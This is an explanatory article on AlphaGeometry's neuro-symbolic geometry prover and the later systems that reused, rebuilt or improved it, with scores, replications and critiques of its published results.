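# The influence of AlphaGeometry on later AI research in mathematics

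## What did AlphaGeometry do, and what was released in January 2024?

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems of plane geometry, the study of points, lines and circles taught in school. Researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University built it and tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, and it solved 25 of them. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described the method in *Nature* on 17 January 2024, and Google DeepMind put the code and a trained model online the same day.

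The program has two parts that alternate. One is DDAR, a rule-based engine that carries out every deduction. The other is a small language model, a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. During a proof, the model is used only to suggest new points for the diagram when DDAR has nothing left to deduce. Such a pairing is usually called neuro-symbolic.

Geometry had been difficult for machine learning because examples were scarce. Provers for algebra and number theory learned from human proofs that people had translated into languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step, but hardly any geometry existed in that form. Trinh and colleagues used a program to generate theorems and proofs, and trained the language model on those instead of translating more human proofs.

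### An isosceles triangle

Trinh and colleagues introduce the system with the example of proving that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, then its angles at B and C are equal. DDAR first derives whatever follows from the premises. With only three points and one pair of equal sides, there is no second triangle to compare with the first, so DDAR runs out of deductions before it reaches the goal.

The language model now gets the problem as a line of text and adds the midpoint D of BC. DDAR runs again with the new facts that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD is shared), so they are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C. If this second run had also failed, the model would have added another point, repeating the process for up to 16 rounds.

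A point like D, which is not in the original problem but is added to help prove it, is called an auxiliary construction. Finding such points is the hard part of olympiad geometry for a machine, because there are infinitely many points it could add. Earlier provers relied on hand-written heuristics. One collection of 18 included a heuristic for when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, which was to extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA.

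The isosceles triangle is a teaching example. The released engine would not stall on it, because the equal-base-angles theorem is already one of its rules, as listed by Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) in *Newclid*, a later rewrite of the engine. The instructions to the code, Google DeepMind's *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, include a problem on which the engine does stall. Given a triangle ABC and a point D with BD perpendicular to AC and CD perpendicular to AB, the task is to prove that AD is perpendicular to BC. DDAR stops after two passes. The model proposes two constructions with a score for each, and the better-scoring one is the point E where AC meets BD. With E in the diagram, DDAR finishes in nine steps.

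### How DDAR deduces

The first two letters stand for "deductive database", a method that Chou, Gao and Zhang published in 2000. It uses a list of rules of the form "if P₁, …, Pₖ are true of some points, then Q is true of them". For example, if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. The engine finds every set of points that meets the conditions of a rule, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats the search until a full pass adds nothing new. The resulting list is called the deduction closure, and it contains everything the rules can derive from the premises.

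Rules of this kind are poorly suited to arithmetic. Olympiad proofs are full of "angle chasing", which means adding and subtracting angles around a figure to show that two are equal, and writing a rule for every possible sum would be hopeless. Trinh and colleagues therefore added algebraic reasoning, the second half of the name, by extending a procedure from an earlier program called GeoLogic. The procedure assigns each line an unknown s, its angle to a fixed horizontal direction, with a half turn counted as zero. Angle ABC then becomes s(AB) − s(BC). Taking logarithms turns ratios of lengths into differences too, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Both kinds of equality then have the linear form a − b = c − d.

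The end of the isosceles proof makes a small system in this notation. The congruent triangles give ∠ABD = ∠DCA, while the goal is ∠ABC = ∠BCA, and to a computer those are different statements because they name different lines. Three equations connect them:

- s(AB) − s(BD) = s(DC) − s(CA), from the congruent triangles
- s(BD) = s(BC), because D lies on BC
- s(DC) = s(BC), for the same reason

Gaussian elimination, which combines equations until unknowns drop out, removes s(BD) and s(DC). This leaves the goal, s(AB) − s(BC) = s(BC) − s(CA).

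Elimination also finds equalities that were not set as goals. In an example from the *Nature* paper, the inputs a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e yield b = d. The engine passes each new equality back to the geometric rules and adds their conclusions to the matrix as new rows, repeating the two steps until neither produces anything new. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors.

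### How the training data were made

The same engine produced the training data. A program first drew nearly a billion random diagrams by combining constructions from a fixed list in sequence, such as a free triangle, a midpoint or the centre of a circle. DDAR then deduced everything it could about each diagram. Each deduced fact is a kind of theorem, and the engine has a record of the steps that led to it.

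That record contains a lot of irrelevant material, so the next step is traceback, which starts from one fact and works backwards to the smallest set of premises and steps that prove it. In the small system above, b = d follows from the first two equations alone, so traceback should leave out the third. For algebraic steps, Trinh and colleagues solve an optimisation problem over whole numbers to find the fewest input equations that combine into the target. For chains of collinear or concyclic points, finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so they use a greedy search instead.

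Traceback can make a theorem more general by identifying premises its proof doesn't need. On the first problem of the 2004 IMO, it showed that the proof never used the premise that a certain point was a midpoint, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem than the translated problem.

The program identifies auxiliary points by comparing the points a proof uses with the points needed to state the problem. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and DDAR deduces from them that the base angles are equal. Traceback returns a proof that uses A, B, C and D, but the triangle and the conclusion can be described without D. D is therefore auxiliary, and the program moves its construction from the premises into the proof. Trinh and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of points the dependency difference. The example then goes into the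 training set as text, in the order premises, conclusion, proof. A model trained to continue such text has to learn to produce "D, the midpoint of BC" after premises and a conclusion that mention only the triangle.

Some auxiliary points found this way were unnecessary, so the program also tried deleting each subset of them and reran DDAR to check whether the conclusion could still be proved. Generating the data took 72 hours on 100,000 processors. This produced about 500 million examples, or about 100 million without duplicates. Only 9 million of those contain an auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad test. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

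The language model was tiny by 2024 standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Trinh and colleagues trained it on all 100 million proofs, then fine-tuned it on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

### The score on thirty problems

No suitable test existed, so Trinh made one, IMO-AG-30, by translating IMO problems from 2000 onwards into a specialised geometry language. Excluding combinatorial problems, about three quarters of the IMO's geometry problems can be written in this language. It cannot express inequalities. The test has 30 entries from 27 contest problems, because three of the problems were each split in two.

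| Method | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Gröbner bases (algebraic) | 4 |
| Deductive database alone | 7 |
| Deductive database with hand-written heuristics | 9 |
| Wu's method (algebraic), the earlier best | 10 |
| DDAR alone | 14 |
| DDAR with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| DDAR with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method turns a theorem into polynomial equations and checks it by elimination, without producing a readable proof. It held the previous best result in January 2024, with 10 problems solved, and a later group used it to solve 15.

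The symbolic engine accounts for much of this. DDAR beat the earlier best without a neural network, and with the old hand-written heuristics it solved 18 problems, seven fewer than with the learned constructions. The gap was smaller on a second set of 231 easier and more varied problems, where DDAR with heuristics solved 92.2% and the full system solved 98.7%. Sicca and colleagues gave the engine's strong performance without the model as their reason for working on the engine and leaving the model for later.

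*AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Trinh and Luong, 2024), put the average IMO gold medallist at 25.9 of the 30 problems. The comparison with the program is rough because contestants get partial credit (4 of 7 marks counts as 0.57 of a problem) and the program does not. The program also started from Trinh's translations of the problems, which are sometimes easier than the originals. On the day of publication, the mathematician Heather Macbeth went through the translations in *AlphaGeometry*, a thread that van Doorn (2024) had opened on the Lean community's chat server. Two translations drop one direction of an "if and only if", and another gives the program an object that contestants must prove exists. Macbeth also listed five missing problems that seemed expressible, and would have called the score "more like 21/32", though she still found it impressive.

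Joseph Myers pointed out in the same discussion that one 2002 problem depends on an angle being under 120 degrees, a condition that the language cannot express. Trinh agreed that solving the translated version proves a weaker result. So the description "near gold-medallist level" holds for the translated problems, and somewhat less firmly for the original contest problems. The best human check was by the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks for all of AlphaGeometry's solutions to the geometry problems from the 2000 and 2015 contests.

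Trinh and colleagues also tested the system with parts of its training removed. Without fine-tuning, it solved 23 problems. Without the first stage, so that the model trained only on proofs with auxiliary points, it solved 21. They took this to suggest that training on proofs the engine can complete unaided helps the model suggest better points. This makes sense because a construction is useful only if it helps the engine prove something it couldn't already prove. But with only thirty problems, differences of two and four from the full system's score are weak evidence about causes.

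AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data, when its search kept 8 candidate sequences of constructions at a time instead of 512, or when the search ran for only two rounds. Each reduced version beat the best hand-written heuristics, which was encouraging for anyone hoping to rebuild the system on a university budget.

### What was in the release

The January 2024 repository contained working code for both provers, DDAR alone and the full AlphaGeometry. Google DeepMind supplied:

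- the engine, including the traceback and the dependency-difference step
- the code that runs the language model and its search, with the trained weights and vocabulary as a separate download
- a file of construction definitions and a file of deduction rules
- both problem sets, the 30 and the 231, in the geometry language

The software carries the Apache 2.0 licence and the weights carry CC BY 4.0. Both allow reuse and modification, commercial use included.

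The released search code was a simplified version, without the parts that depended on Google DeepMind's internal infrastructure. These included the code for running the model on several GPUs and DDAR on many CPUs at once. The instructions gave the settings used to score 25, but staying within IMO time limits required four V100 GPUs and 250 CPU workers, and users had to write the parallel code themselves. The repository changed little after its release. Outsiders and automatic update tools proposed 39 changes, and Google DeepMind had merged none of them by a later count.

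The release did not include the training data or the program that drew the random diagrams. The data statement in *Nature* refers readers to the paper's supplementary material, which contains the test problems, their solutions and the numbers behind the charts. The repository's file list includes neither the training data nor the program. The day after publication, Trinh wrote on the Lean server that he hoped to analyse the training data further and would "try to release it later".

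Outsiders could therefore run the trained model and reuse the engine from the first day. To train their own model, they could use the released list of constructions and traceback code, but they had to write the diagram sampler and the filtering code themselves and find the computing time. In September 2025, Zhu, Wang and colleagues still named the lack of public training data as the most serious limit on work in the field in *GenesisGeo*. They generated 21.8 million problems to get around it.

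## What did others find when they ran and rebuilt the code?

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, but it solved 15 when Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran it for *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

They entered the problems by hand into Java Geometry Expert, an older open-source program that includes Wu's method. The program lacks the constructions needed for four of the problems, so the 15 it solved were out of 26. On an ordinary laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each and the last took three minutes. On the problems it couldn't solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

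Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method and DDAR side by side, stopping when either finished. Together they solved 21 problems, still on the laptop and with a limit of five minutes per problem. Combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry raised the total to 27, above the average gold medallist's 25.9. Combining methods this way cannot lower the score, so the rise in both totals means little. The newly solved problems are more informative. Of the 15 problems Wu's method solved, DDAR alone could not prove seven, and the full AlphaGeometry had failed on two (the second half of 2008 Problem 1, and 2021 Problem 3).

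In the original table, the best program without a neural network solved 18 problems. The pooled methods solved 21, which cuts AlphaGeometry's lead over symbolic methods from seven problems to four. This doesn't show that the older methods alone had nearly matched AlphaGeometry, because one of the two pooled methods is DDAR, whose algebraic part was new in AlphaGeometry. Sinha and colleagues accept that Wu's method gives no readable proof, but argue that this is a poor reason to dismiss it.

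### The engine, rewritten

Sicca and colleagues examined the code in more depth. They released Newclid in November 2024 to make AlphaGeometry's 16,000 lines of tangled code easier to install and extend, and they found several surprises during the work.

The file of deduction rules in Google DeepMind's release lists only some of the rules the engine can use. Others are written into the program code. They cover steps that people take without noticing, such as going from "these lines are perpendicular" to "they form an angle of 90 degrees". The engine used these rules without naming them, and some steps in its proofs had no stated reason. Newclid attaches a justification to every step.

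The engine also lacked some elementary geometry. It could not work with the length of a segment or use the Pythagorean theorem, and it could not calculate the third angle of a triangle from the other two. Its rules did not include the fact that points on a circle are equally far from the centre. Sicca and colleagues described the program as overfitted to olympiad geometry.

They first tried adding more advanced theorems to the rules, which shortened some proofs but did not solve any more of the thirty problems. Adding two elementary facts about circles let Newclid prove all of 2008 Problem 1, whereas AlphaGeometry had proved only the first half. But the group had also added four auxiliary points to the diagram by hand, so the result shows that the engine improved, but not that a complete system would have found the proof.

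Sicca and colleagues wrongly predicted that such an engine could never solve two of the problems. In 2008 Problem 6, two circles have four common tangent lines, which cross at six points, and only one of these points has the property that contestants must prove. The input language cannot specify which point is meant, so Sicca and colleagues argued that any proof would apply equally to the other five, and therefore no proof could exist. They made a similar argument about 2021 Problem 3, where a point has to lie inside a triangle. A year later Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, solved both problems with an engine built on Newclid, and Wu's method had already solved the second. The argument probably fails because some of the engine's rules check the coordinates of the drawn diagram,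 so a proof can depend on which crossing point the diagram contains.

Sicca and colleagues also used the published scores to argue that the language model contributed less than the engine. The model's lead over hand-written heuristics was 23 percentage points on the 30 IMO problems but only 6.5 on the set of 231 problems, which they considered more representative because it is larger.

The arithmetic is right, but the model's lead on the 231 problems could hardly have been bigger, because the engine with heuristics left only about 18 unsolved. The model reduced that to 3. It solved a larger share of the remaining problems there than on the IMO set, where it reduced the number unsolved from 12 to 5. The results on the 231 problems are good evidence that most easier problems don't need a learned construction, but they give little evidence of how good the model is on the ones that do.

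### Two of the published proofs

When the Newclid group ran DDAR repeatedly on the same problem with the same settings, they got different proofs. They traced this to the diagram, where the program gives the points partly random coordinates before it starts. This can flip a triangle from clockwise to anticlockwise. The code for similar and congruent triangles contained a hidden check on that orientation, so a flip could change the steps of the proof.

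One proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper depends on a random choice that AlphaGeometry did not record. For 2009 Problem 2, the program added a point D at one of the two places where two circles cross, picked at random. If D is the other crossing, step 11 of the printed proof is false under the engine's convention for angles, and step 15 is false under any convention. Sicca and colleagues forced the other choice and confirmed that DDAR then finds no proof. The theorem is not affected, since anyone proving it may choose either crossing, but a reader who follows the printed construction could easily draw the figure in which the proof fails.

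The published proof of 2020 Problem 1 has a worse fault. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that its ninth step combines ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE in a way that works only if M, N and E are collinear, which no earlier step establishes. They therefore put AlphaGeometry's score at 24.

Duan and colleagues suspected a programming mistake. The US coach had checked only the proofs from the 2000 and 2015 contests, which did not include this one. One bad proof among 25 hardly changes the result, but a rule-based engine is supposed to prevent any unjustified step. Duan and colleagues had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

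### Random points in place of the language model

That system, HAGeo, runs on ordinary processors without a neural network. Duan and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They began with a baseline that adds auxiliary points at random. If the engine cannot solve a problem, the baseline adds points in up to six rounds and runs the engine again. If that fails too, it starts over with different points. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the baseline solved 25 of the 30 problems.

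The full version chooses which points to add more carefully, by looking for coincidences in the diagram. One example is a segment's midpoint that also lies on a circle not used to define it. Another is a point where three lines cross, since two would be enough to fix it. The program finds such points by computing with coordinates, which DDAR needs anyway for its own checks, and then picks among them at random. This version solved 28 of the 30 problems.

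Duan and colleagues also thought the thirty problems were too few and mostly too easy. They built HAGeo-409, a set of 409 olympiad problems that users of ShuZhiMi, an olympiad mathematics app, had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. The table shows the number of problems solved at each level.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
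|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 (43.3%) | 204 (49.9%) | 263 (64.3%) | 287 (70.2%) |

Random guessing did better than a trained model in this comparison, but AlphaGeometry was also working with a much slower engine. On the same machine, its DDAR engine averaged 42.77 seconds on the IMO problems, while HAGeo's averaged 1.75 seconds. Duan and colleagues stopped every engine run after 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry's engine must have hit that limit fairly often, since added points give it more to deduce, while HAGeo's would seldom have come near it. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, HAGeo's can also reason about two points that turn out to be the same.

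AlphaGeometry also ran a smaller search than in the original tests. To fit the work into an hour and a half on 64 processor cores, Duan and colleagues let it keep 16 candidate sequences of constructions for up to 8 rounds. Trinh and colleagues had kept 512 sequences for up to 16 rounds, and AlphaGeometry solved four fewer IMO problems when they kept only 8 sequences. The smaller search plausibly lowered its score on the harder set too, though nobody has measured by how much. For the thirty IMO problems, Duan and colleagues used AlphaGeometry's published score, minus the faulty proof.

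The results don't include a test in which AlphaGeometry's model proposes points for HAGeo's engine and is compared with random points over the same number of runs. Without that test, we can't conclude that the network is useless. But AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 is weak evidence that the network learned a feel for geometry, because a fast engine can match that score with a few thousand random guesses.

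The comparison between HAGeo and random points is much cleaner, since both used the same engine and the same number of attempts. HAGeo solved 263 problems, while random points solved 204, and quadrupling the random attempts raised their total only to 218. The choice of points therefore matters, and more random attempts don't make up for choosing poorly. AlphaGeometry's network had also beaten hand-written heuristics on its own engine, but those heuristics were fixed patterns, and HAGeo's rules are clearly a stronger baseline.

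### Where the code went

Much of the later work on the code used Newclid. Zhu and colleagues used it to rebuild the data generator that Google DeepMind had left out of the release. Generating their data took a week on 50 processor threads, roughly a thousandth of the processor time used for the original data. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on only the new problems. The resulting system, GenesisGeo, solved 24 of the 30 IMO problems with one model and 26 with two together. It solved 228 problems in the 231-problem set, the same share as AlphaGeometry.

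This is the best outside evidence that the published method works, though Zhu and colleagues didn't repeat it exactly. They started from a model that already had general training and made Newclid's engine 120 times faster. In a less direct reuse, Zhao and colleagues had a large language model interact with their Newclid-based engine and solved 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, a larger successor to the original test.

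Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, then worked with Newclid's creators on version 3.0 and wrote a new engine, Yuclid, in the fast programming language C++. Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* announced both as open releases. PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, dates version 3.0.0 of the accompanying data generator to 14 August 2025.

Yuclid is up to 500 times faster than AlphaGeometry's engine, according to the Harmonic team's report *Aristotle* (2025). Much of the speedup comes from numerical checks. Before deducing anything, Yuclid finds every instance of a rule whose conditions and conclusion hold for the diagram's coordinates, and it tries to prove only those. It also keeps its system of equations partly solved, so that each new fact updates the earlier elimination instead of restarting it. With the diagrams already built, Yuclid takes about 0.4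 seconds on a single processor core to run through all 30 problems without auxiliary points. It solves 17 and exhausts its rules on the rest, while AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14.

The rules improved as well as the speed. Yuclid can reason about squared lengths, using the fact that AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when AC² + BD² = AD² + BC². If D is the same point as A, this becomes the Pythagorean theorem. Harmonic also found new rules in the synthetic data it used to train the language model. It searched for problems with at most four points that needed an auxiliary construction, and turned several into rules so that the engine would no longer need the construction.

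Harmonic used Yuclid in Aristotle, a system that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. Aristotle handles most mathematics in Lean but passes plane geometry to a separate solver. This solver follows AlphaGeometry's approach, in which a trained model suggests points to add when Yuclid gets stuck. It proved Problem 2 after people translated the statement by hand. This is a weak test of the trained model, because Duan and colleagues solved the same problem in under 20 seconds without one.

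The maintainers of Newclid describe it as a successor to AlphaGeometry, and the first Python example in their documentation is the perpendicular-lines problem from Google DeepMind's instructions, with the extra point E already added. Hobbyists worked from the original code instead. AG4Masses is a modified copy whose creator hoped to make it about 100 times more efficient, enough to solve IMO problems on a household computer within a day.

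### Translating the problems

Even with faster engines, users had the tedious task of putting each problem into a formal language. Newclid lets users draw the figure in GeoGebra, a popular geometry program, and type only the goal. In *NL2AGBench*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could translate problems from English into AlphaGeometry's input language.

They chose 48 of the 231 easier problems, leaving out those that took too long to run, and gave ten models the official definitions and hand-written advice on syntax. GPT-5.4 did best, with 75% of its translations working. When the prompt also included 54 examples, Gemini 3.1 reached 83.3%, and the largest open model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, went from 12.5% to 45.8%. When Duan and colleagues used the older GPT-4o to translate contest problems into HAGeo's language, fewer than 20% of its translations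 passed a numerical check without repairs.

Xiao and colleagues count a translation as successful if AlphaGeometry runs it without error. This catches many mistakes of meaning as well as syntax, because a false statement makes the program hang, and they treat five minutes without output as a failure. Sicca and colleagues had found the likely cause of the hang, a loop that redraws the diagram until the goal looks true, and had limited it to 10,000 tries in Newclid. A translation can still pass if it turns the problem into a different true theorem. The correct translations have been in AlphaGeometry's public repository since January 2024, so the models' training data may include some of the answers.

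## How did later geometry provers change the design?

AlphaGeometry's input language could express only 66% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and improving the engine or model would not have helped with the rest. Google DeepMind's successor, AlphaGeometry2, expanded the language and changed almost every other part of the system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) describes the new system. Trieu Trinh, one of its joint first authors, was also the first author of the original AlphaGeometry paper.

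### What AlphaGeometry2 can express

AlphaGeometry's original language had nine kinds of statement, such as "these three points lie on a line". AlphaGeometry2 adds questions that ask for the size of an angle or a ratio, and equations that add up several angles or lengths. It also adds locus problems, which are about movement, such as when one point stays on a fixed line as another moves around a circle.

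To generate locus theorems, the program tracks which points control the positions of others. If A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then B and C control D. Suppose the engine proves that X, Y and Z lie on one line, and some point controls Z but not X or Y. Moving that point moves Z while X and Y stay fixed, so Z must travel along the line XY.

The original language also allowed at most two conditions per point, so that the program could draw the points one after another. A triangle whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2·IB breaks that rule, because two angle bisectors already fix I. AlphaGeometry2 accepts such problems and looks for a diagram numerically, starting from rough positions and adjusting all the coordinates together until every condition holds. Chervonyi and colleagues tried this method on 44 problems and found diagrams for 43.

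With these additions, the language covers 44 of the 50 entries (88%) in IMO-AG-50, the new test set. AlphaGeometry2 solves 42 of the 50 (84%). The first version solves 27 (54%), and the average gold medallist scores 40.9.

Much of the improvement comes from the new language. Of the fifteen additional problems solved, five are among the original thirty, where the score rose from 25 to 30. The other ten are among the twenty that IMO-AG-50 added, and the old language could express only about three of those twenty. So AlphaGeometry could not have attempted at least nine of the fifteen.

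### A faster engine that can merge points

The first engine could not handle two points with different names and the same position, so it could not use a common proof technique. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a circle ω. It may be easier to let X′ be a point where a meets ω and prove that X′ also lies on b. Then X′ is on both lines, so it is the same point as X, and X is on the circle. The new engine can complete this proof once the language model suggests X′.

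The engine is also over 300 times faster. The old version searched for similar triangles by trying combinations of points, and in the worst case the work grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new version goes through the triples of points once, computes a code for each triangle's shape and looks for repeated codes. Google DeepMind also rewrote the elimination step in C++. On 25 IMO problems that the engine cannot solve without extra points, the old version took about 1,180 seconds to make all the deductions it could, and the new one took 3.4 seconds.

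Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately kept the new engine's logical strength close to the original's. Without a language model, it solves 16 of the 50 problems, compared with 14 for the original. Its speed helps mainly by letting the system test far more suggested points and generate more data in the same time.

### Data, models and shared facts

The training data still come from random diagrams and traceback. The diagrams are up to twice as large and the proofs up to ten times as long, and half of the roughly 300 million theorems need an auxiliary construction, up from 9%. A faster way of removing unnecessary points made the larger diagrams practical. The old program tested every subset of points, which takes about a million checks for 20 points. The new program checks each point once, starting with the last one constructed, and removes it if the proof still works without it.

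The language models now use the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, with up to 3.3 billion parameters. Several other changes made no difference to the score of a model used alone: a specialised vocabulary instead of Gemini's ordinary one, training on English sentences instead of the geometry language, starting from a model already trained on mathematics, and adding a picture of the diagram. But models that differed in these ways suggested somewhat different points, and together they solved more problems than any one of them did.

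The model also gets more information than the original, which received only the problem statement. Along with that statement, it receives three lists: facts the engine has proved, further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and facts that merely hold in the drawn diagram.

AlphaGeometry2 combines the models by running several searches at once. One adds a single point at a time, as AlphaGeometry did, and another adds several together. The deeper searches consider fewer candidates. When an attempt fails, the engine saves to a shared database whatever it proved about the original points. If one search adds a midpoint, proves that AB is parallel to CD and then gets stuck, every other search can use that fact without adding the midpoint. A single search solves 38 of the 50 problems, and the full set of searches solves 42.

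One result suggests that a model needs little training to be useful here. After only 250 training steps, one model with a single search solved 27 problems, as many as the finished AlphaGeometry, though 16 of those need no model. The search also matters a great deal. When Chervonyi and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer, it solved 2 of the 26 problems that need extra points.

The new system was also tested on a new problem, Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO. It solved the problem within 30 seconds by adding one point, and Joseph Myers, an outside grader who had questioned one of the original translations, gave the proof full marks. People still had to translate the problem by hand that year. Gemini can now translate 33 of the 44 problems that the system's language can express, and in 2025 the system solved the contest's geometry problem from the English text in 20 seconds.

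### TongGeometry: searching for problems as well as proofs

AlphaGeometry2 still draws its diagrams at random, while TongGeometry, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, searches for them. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, represent all possible constructions as a tree. The root is a blank page, each branch adds an object such as a midpoint or a circle, and each path from the root is a diagram. Statistics from 196 past olympiad problems guide the program towards branches that people tend to use. The program can also save a promising partial diagram and restart from there.

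The engine then uses traceback, as AlphaGeometry's did, to extract theorems and their auxiliary points from each diagram. The system uses the same tree to solve a contest problem, starting from the given figure. One language model suggests the next branch, and a second estimates how many steps remain after each suggestion.

The search for problems ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours, close to what AlphaGeometry's data had taken. It produced 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions, against 9 million for AlphaGeometry, but many of them share a diagram. A tree of constructions can reach the same diagram by many routes, for example by drawing two midpoints in either order, so the program discarded about 16% of its paths and 35% of the resulting configurations as repeats. Zhang and colleagues do not give the test for deciding that two diagrams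 are the same. About 71 million distinct configurations remained, each supplying about 95 theorems on average, with different goals proved from the same diagram and extra points.

Of the 6.7 billion theorems, 4.1 billion are symmetric. Zhang and colleagues count symmetric theorems because they needed a way to pick a few contest problems out of billions, and olympiad committees look for elegance. Symmetry has nothing to do with whether a theorem is true or hard to prove. In one of their examples, D, E and F are the feet of the altitudes of triangle ABC, and H is the point where the altitudes meet. The centre of the circle through D, E and F is the midpoint of the segment from A to the centre of the circle through B, C and H. Swapping B with C, and E with F, leaves the statement unchanged.

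That theorem is also a known lemma, and it was one of four problems the group submitted to the Beijing round of China's 2024 high-school league. The organisers chose another of the four as the only geometry problem on the paper. The group sent six more proposals to the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, a contest run by coaches of the US team, and two reached its shortlist. The abstract of the journal version, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), describes all three as "selected" for olympiads. For the two American problems, the preprint's evidence is an organiser's email confirming that they were shortlisted and mentioning heavy edits to the wording. People also did much of the choosing, since an IMO gold medallist and a member of China's national team had examined a batch of candidates before the group submitted any.

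TongGeometry solves all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. The slowest solution took just under 38 minutes, within the 90-minute limit. Without its second model, which estimates the remaining steps, it solves 28. Its engine has no algebraic component, but alone it solves 18 problems, four more than AlphaGeometry's engine.

The gap is wider on the group's own test of 225 olympiad problems, where its system solved 183 and AlphaGeometry solved 102. This test is less neutral because its problems come from the same pool that supplied the guiding statistics, although none of them appears in the training data. Chervonyi and colleagues object to this kind of guidance more generally. They start only from random diagrams, to rule out contamination and to find theorems that people might not think of. However, a system meant to propose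 contest problems should produce problems that resemble past ones.

### Closed code

In a later version of their GenesisGeo report, Zhu and colleagues write that they can't compare their prover directly with AlphaGeometry2 or ByteDance's geometry prover because the models for both are unreleased. They also could not test HAGeo's engine because its code is closed.

Google DeepMind has released part of AlphaGeometry2. The October 2025 journal paper links to a repository containing a Python version of the engine and 27 translated IMO problems with diagrams and solutions. The models, training code and parallel search code remain private because they depend on Google's internal infrastructure. This is less than the original AlphaGeometry release of January 2024, which included trained weights and a simplified search.

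The engine has still been useful without a language model. Zhu and colleagues ran it with extra points chosen by HAGeo's rules, and it solved 25 of the 30 problems. Google DeepMind's version had solved 28 with a trained model and a single search. The two runs had different budgets, but the comparison suggests that the model helps solve a few more problems than good heuristics do on much the same engine.

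It is less clear whether TongGeometry has been released. Its preprint offers no code. Zhu and colleagues do not list it among the provers with unreleased models, but they report only its published score and did not run it on their larger tests. In August 2026, Li, Bi and colleagues wrote in *Euclid-Omni* that no IMO-level system had released its training data or the program that generates it. This claim was too broad, because Zhu and colleagues had already published their 21.8 million problems, but it is true of the largest systems.

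### Four systems, four changes

Later groups kept AlphaGeometry's basic loop of suggesting a construction and running an engine, but each concentrated on a different part. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the system in the open and then added pictures. In *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance made TongGeometry's method much faster and named the result Seed-Geometry. Zhao and colleagues gave the engine to a general language-model agent, InternGeometry, and Li and colleagues wrote a new engine.

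| System | Main change | Training problems | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenesisGeo, later version | Open rebuild; the model also sees the diagram | 1 million | 29 of 30 | 60 minutes per problem, eight A100 GPUs |
| Seed-Geometry | TongGeometry's approach with a much faster engine | 230 million | 43 of 50 | Distributed search on many GPUs |
| InternGeometry | General language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning | 13,000 | 44 of 50 | Up to 256 attempts of 200 steps each |
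| Euclid-Omni | New engine that also handles calculation problems | 100,000 | 22 of 30 | 90 minutes per problem |

The first GenesisGeo solved 24 problems with one model. The later version uses a two-billion-parameter model that can read images, trained on problems that all need an auxiliary construction. It solves 28 of the 30 IMO problems without pictures and 29 with them. Zhu and colleagues also tried HAGeo-style points on the same engine, a comparison close to one missing from the work on HAGeo. With 8,192 attempts per problem, those points solved 26 of the 30 IMO problems and 270 of the 404 usable problems in HAGeo-409. On the larger set, the text-only model also solved 270, and the model with pictures solved 278. The trained model's advantage over a good heuristic looks small, although Zhu and colleagues warn that the two search budgets are not directly comparable.

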